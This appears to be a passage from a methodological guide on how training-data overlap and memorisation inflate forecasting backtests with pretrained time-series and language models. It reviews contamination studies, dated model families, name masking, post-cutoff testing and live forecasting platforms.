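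A factor can replicate in this sense and still earn less than its first paper reported. Jensen and colleagues test whether the return before trading costs is reliably above zero, while McLean and Pontiff measure how far it has fallen. Their results are also consistent with the much larger fall in the bank strategies, because a published factor is usually a simple rule, while a bank can adjust many details of a product before selling it.

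## When a pretrained model has already seen the test period

Every safeguard so far assumes that the researcher controls what the model learns from. This is not true of a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large collection of text or other data. Researchers apply it to their own task, often without training it further.

*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who feeds a model returns up to December 2009 and asks it to forecast January 2010. The input ends before the forecast month, but if the model's training data ran to 2015, its parameters already reflect January 2010 and the years after it. The researcher's own split can't fix this because it only controls the input. Every such forecast therefore needs documentation of when its input data ends and when the model's training data ends.

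### Direct and indirect overlap

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that overlap between training and test data can inflate a score. In direct overlap, the training data includes the test series itself, while in indirect overlap it includes only related series from the same dates. For example, a model trained on Germany's DAX index through 2020 has learned the shape of that spring's crash, which may help it forecast the American S&P 500 over the same weeks.

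Rodrigo and Ortiz trained two models on bus, road and train traffic in Madrid, then used them to forecast metro ridership, which was in neither model's training data. The first model's training data stopped before the metro test period, while the second's continued to the end of it. The first model's average error was 439, and the second's was 248, which is 43% lower. Nearly all the training series moved closely with metro ridership, so this is close to the worst case for this kind of leakage.

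Meyer and colleagues then ran a more diluted test, with 484 training series that included seven stock indices. One model's index data stopped in December 2019, and the other's ran through 2020. The second model's average error in forecasting the S&P 500 was about 12% lower than the first's up to 1 May 2020 and almost the same afterwards. It did better during the crash in eight of ten runs. All ten runs forecast the same index through the same crash, so the experiment shows that indirect overlap can help but not how much it usually does.

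Direct overlap is hard to avoid when comparing many models. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 time-series models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been in any of the 22 models' training data. A researcher who uses a single model only has to avoid that model's training data, but can be sure of doing so only if its developer has published a full list.

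Checking a dataset's name against a list of the model's pretraining datasets is not enough. One set of electricity records circulates as both "Electricity" and "ECL", and two different car-ride datasets, one covering Uber and the other Lyft, share a name. If there is no list, a low forecasting error does not prove overlap, because a model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series it never trained on. *TSFMAudit* (2026) instead trains the model briefly on the dataset and measures how quickly its loss falls and how far its parameters move.

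### How much overlap helps time-series models

*GIFT-Eval* (2024), a collection of forecasting tasks, compares the original version of Moirai, a pretrained forecasting model that had trained on some of the collection's data, with a new version that the GIFT-Eval team trained without that data. The original usually did better on the affected datasets, especially at long horizons. In a summary by Meyer and colleagues, its average percentage error was 8 points lower than the new version's at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. The gap was 34 points for the largest of three model sizes and 4 points for the smallest.

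These averages are shaky. They come from 36 comparisons, six of which repeat the figures for another dataset, apparently because of a copying error. Three comparisons, two of them identical, account for nearly two thirds of the large model's average gain. The two versions' training collections also differ in more than the overlap, so overlap may not be the only reason for the gap.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, isolate direct overlap more carefully. They used daily US rainfall records from 2010 to 2014. Some of the rain gauges are in the training files of Chronos, another pretrained forecaster, while neighbouring gauges from the same network are not. Each test gave the model 512 days of data and scored its forecast for the next 64. The team matched 299 of 300 test windows to the training files value by value.

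All four sizes of Chronos had a slightly higher loss on the rain gauges in their training data than on the other gauges, although overlap should have lowered the loss if it had helped. Five models from other families, whose published training lists do not include those gauges, also did worse on them, so the gauges are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the team calculated that the largest advantage from overlap consistent with the data is about 5% of the loss, or up to 5.7% if nearby gauges, which record the same storms, count as one unit. For one of the models, an advantage of 4.8% would mean giving about 10% more probability to the rainfall that occurred.

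This bound has several limits:

- It covers one variable and one model family.
- The gauges did not enter the training data at random. The adjustment assumes that a single measure of difficulty, based on how much rain fell relative to the usual daily change, captures every relevant difference between the groups.
- It concerns the model's training loss, not the usual error measures. About 73% of days were dry, so the typical forecast was zero rain and those measures barely changed from one model to another.
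- Chronos had trained on other records of the same storms, so the bound leaves out indirect overlap and general familiarity with American weather.
- The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more. The bound is tighter because the measured difference went the other way.

To find out when overlap would matter, Yang and colleagues added rainfall windows to a new training set and continued training six models on it. The table shows how many times a model had to process a window before its fit to that window improved detectably more than its fit to windows left out of training. Near-duplicates had a correlation of 0.99 with the original window, and blends mixed the original with another series. The highest number of repetitions tested was 320.

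| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, both versions | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, both sizes | 20 | none | none |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | none | none | none |

A finer test lowered the threshold for exact copies to 8 in the larger Chronos model and 9 in one version of TimesFM. The team estimates that Chronos's original training included each day of these rainfall records about once and almost never a whole test window, which is consistent with the lack of a visible advantage. The planted windows made up 19% of the new training set and came last in training, so they should be easier to memorise than a series in an ordinary pretraining collection.

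The results for Moirai seem to conflict. The small model did not detectably memorise any planted window, yet Moirai appeared to gain a lot from overlap in GIFT-Eval. Most of that gain was in the larger versions, and Yang and colleagues could not train the large one stably. A model can also benefit from a dataset without memorising any part of it, for example by learning how a particular city's traffic behaves. Comparing whole training collections captures this benefit, which planting single windows misses.

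In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found signs that a pretrained model can benefit from familiarity with a type of data even when the test data is new. They tested six pretrained models on series from January 2026 onwards, after all six had been released. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's training data. On Wikipedia series, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on average than the Chronos models, compared with 0.09 places on weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. The effect is modest, and TimesFM may suit Wikipedia traffic for other reasons.

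This familiarity is a real advantage for forecasting Wikipedia traffic. The score is too optimistic only when a researcher takes it as evidence about other kinds of data. In the same test, the pretrained models beat the simpler methods on five of seven groups of series, but a classical method ranked first on electricity.

### Language models that forecast returns

Text carries a more obvious risk, because articles written after an event often give the company, the date and the outcome together. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

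They turned this question into a test. For each company and date, the model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the measure of recall is

L = P(up) + P(down).

They then had the model classify 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price, and estimated

next-day return = a × signal + b × L + c × (signal × L),

along with terms for each company and date. The signal is 1, 0 or −1. If memory contributes to the forecasts, the signal should predict returns better where recall is high, so c should be positive.

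The interaction was positive. Moving from neutral to good predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher where L was zero and 0.30 points higher where L was one. In a second test, which used transcripts of company earnings calls to predict investment spending, the interaction was also positive but only just significant (t = 2.01). Increasing recall by one standard deviation strengthened the signal by about 32% of its average effect for headlines and 12% for earnings calls. These percentages don't measure how much of the forecasting power is false.

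The interaction may have another explanation. Recall was highest in 2020, when news coverage was heavy and prices moved sharply, and headlines may matter more at such times even if the model remembers nothing. The recall answers are better evidence of memorization, because they predicted returns even though the model had received no headline.

Recall fell almost to zero in 2024, after the model's training data ended, which supports interpreting L as memory. Gao and colleagues also report that the interaction was no longer significant in 2024. This adds little further support, because L varied too little that year for the regression to estimate c precisely.

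### Comparing earlier and later versions of a model

A more direct approach is to compare versions of one model whose training data end at different dates. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, with data ending in successive years from 2013 to 2024. The models classified 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, and a daily portfolio bought shares with good news and shorted those with bad news. In the clean version, each year's headlines went to the model whose data ended the year before, while in the other version the 2024 model classified them all. The team repeated the comparison with two other families of dated models, PIT and ChronoGPT.

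| Model | Sharpe ratio, dated versions | Sharpe ratio, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, base | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT, tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, tuned | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The later version did better in five of the six comparisons, but memory may not explain the whole difference. The 2024 DatedGPT also scores slightly higher than the 2013 one on general language tests (41.8 against 39.4), so it may be better at interpreting headlines. Yan and colleagues think differences in data quality are an unlikely explanation.

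Their headline figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 hundredths of a percentage point per standard deviation, is harder to accept. It comes from a regression of returns on the clean signal and on the difference between the later signal and the clean one. They treat a positive coefficient on the difference as the value of future information. But if two clean models scored the same headlines equally accurately with independent errors, each signal would contain information the other lacked. The difference between them would then get a positive coefficient, half the size of the one on the first signal, even without future information. Comparing the signals' predictions directly is safer. One standard deviation of the signal predicted 28.3 hundredths of a point with the dated versions and 33.0 with the latest one, a difference of 4.7.

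Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on numerical models and found the opposite. They used yearly versions of Chronos and TimesFM, each trained from scratch on share returns, to forecast stock markets one to 12 months ahead. For each forecast year, they compared the version whose training data ended just before that year with the next three versions, giving all four the same history of returns. When trained on American shares, the later versions had a larger squared error for the US market in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. An investor who used the later versions' one-month forecasts would typically have been worse off by the equivalent of 1.77 percentage points of guaranteed return a year.

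A short calculation shows how extra information can do harm. If e is the error of the clean forecast and r is the change that the later version makes to it, the mean squared error changes by

E[r²] − 2 × E[e × r].

The first term always increases the error, so the later version does better only if its changes point towards the truth often enough to outweigh that increase. Here the changes were large but poorly matched to the errors, which describes the loss in accuracy but doesn't explain it. It remains puzzling that adding one more year of data from before the forecast reduced the error by 0.72 points, while adding the forecast year itself raised it by 5.65 points. Both figures are measured as a percentage of the error from always predicting the historical average.

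The 20 combinations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from five variants of two designs and forecast the same market. The result also depends on the training data. When the models were trained on shares from around the world, the later versions were typically slightly better on the US market, by 1.37 points.

The language models and the numerical ones may differ because their inputs differ. A headline with a company's name can trigger recall of a specific event. A column of monthly returns has no name or date attached, so a model would have to recognise the sequence itself. No study has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of model the same task. For either kind, a forecast from a model trained on later data was not available at the time, so the backtest is invalid even if the model scores poorly.

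### Training a model only up to a date

A model whose training data end before the forecast date can't have memorised the outcome. The main drawback is that such models are less capable. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of high-end GPU time to train and has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models. The larger Llama-2-7B reached a Sharpe ratio of 4.01 on the same headlines, but its training data cover much of the test period, so nobody can tell how much of its lead comes from skill rather than memorisation.

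Later knowledge can also enter through the instruction data and the model's design. A modern language model generated the questions and answers used to train DatedGPT to follow instructions. Yan and colleagues restricted its output to words from documents of the right year, plus common connecting words, but the model still determined which facts the questions covered. Chen and colleagues note that the models' architectures are also too recent for anyone to have used at the historical forecast dates.

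### Hiding names and dates

Replacing "Kodak" with "Company A" and removing the date takes little effort and can be done with any model, but it also removes legitimate knowledge, such as what Kodak makes and who its competitors are. The model may still identify the company, because a loan to a former camera company to make drug ingredients points to Kodak even without the name. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models still recalled past values after researchers had masked the identifying details.

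Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the names in and correct the output instead. They run the model once with the full financial data and once with a prompt that asks it to recall the outcome from the name and date alone. The corrected score for each possible next word is

(1 + α) × (score with the data) − α × (score from recall),

where α is larger when the model is unusually confident about that company on that date. In backtests on five large companies from 2010 to 2020, this cut one model's average return by 67.1%. For the three larger of the five models, results for 2025 changed little, as they should if there was nothing to recall. But a lower past return does not prove that the method removed the right amount. It could leave some memory in place or take out some sound reasoning.

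### Testing only after the training cutoff

Restricting the test to dates after training ended removes both direct and indirect overlap. Meyer and colleagues argue that a test comparing several models should start after the latest training date of any of them. These restrictions leave little data. By the earlier formula, one year of returns gives a Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 1, and the wait for enough data starts again with every new model.

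As with the new ImageNet images, a lower score after the cutoff may only mean that the new cases are harder. The later period can also be easier. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, by about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges. In the headline study, the signal's average effect was 0.21 percentage points up to 2023 and 0.44 in 2024, which the model's training data did not cover.

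When a method has no memory of either period, comparing its scores on both shows how much the periods themselves differ. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) made this comparison with five large technology shares over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. Buying and holding returned about 25% in both periods. The table shows returns in percentage points above the buy-and-hold return.

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
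|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The effect of memory can be estimated by subtracting the change in a simple rule's result from the change in Llama's. The estimate is 13 points with recent winners as the control, 4 with recent losers and 25 with moving averages. With five shares and two half-years, it depends largely on the choice of control. The comparison also lacks a clean cutoff for DeepSeek, because its training data reportedly ran into July 2024, the first month of the later period.

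Control models are more useful when their scores are stable across the training cutoff. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) splits its tasks at June 2024, the training cutoff of two language models. The scores of two numerical models that were not trained on the tasks changed by less than 2% between the periods, so a large change in a language model's score would be hard to attribute to a change in task difficulty. The benchmark is also designed to update automatically, because data that is new today may be in the next model's training set.

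### Forecasting live

Recording forecasts before the outcomes exist gives the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on what a developer says about the training data. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for electricity prices, demand and generation. In each round, the platform releases the latest 1,000 observations and accepts forecasts only until the next observation is due, 15 minutes or an hour later. It scores the forecasts one to three days later, once the outcomes are in. It also stores the data as they stood at each moment, so later corrections can't alter the record of what a model received.

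The platform ranks models by comparing them in pairs, round by round, and gives wide intervals to those that have entered few rounds. It computes these intervals by replaying the same rounds in different orders, so they leave out the uncertainty from having observed only those rounds. Even a narrow interval therefore does not establish that one model is better. A team that enters twenty models and reports the best one still benefits from luck.

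Live testing suits quantities that are measured often and published quickly. For 12-month returns, a year of testing yields only one independent outcome per market. However long it runs, a live test also can't show how the model would have forecast past crises, such as those of 2008 and the spring of 2020.
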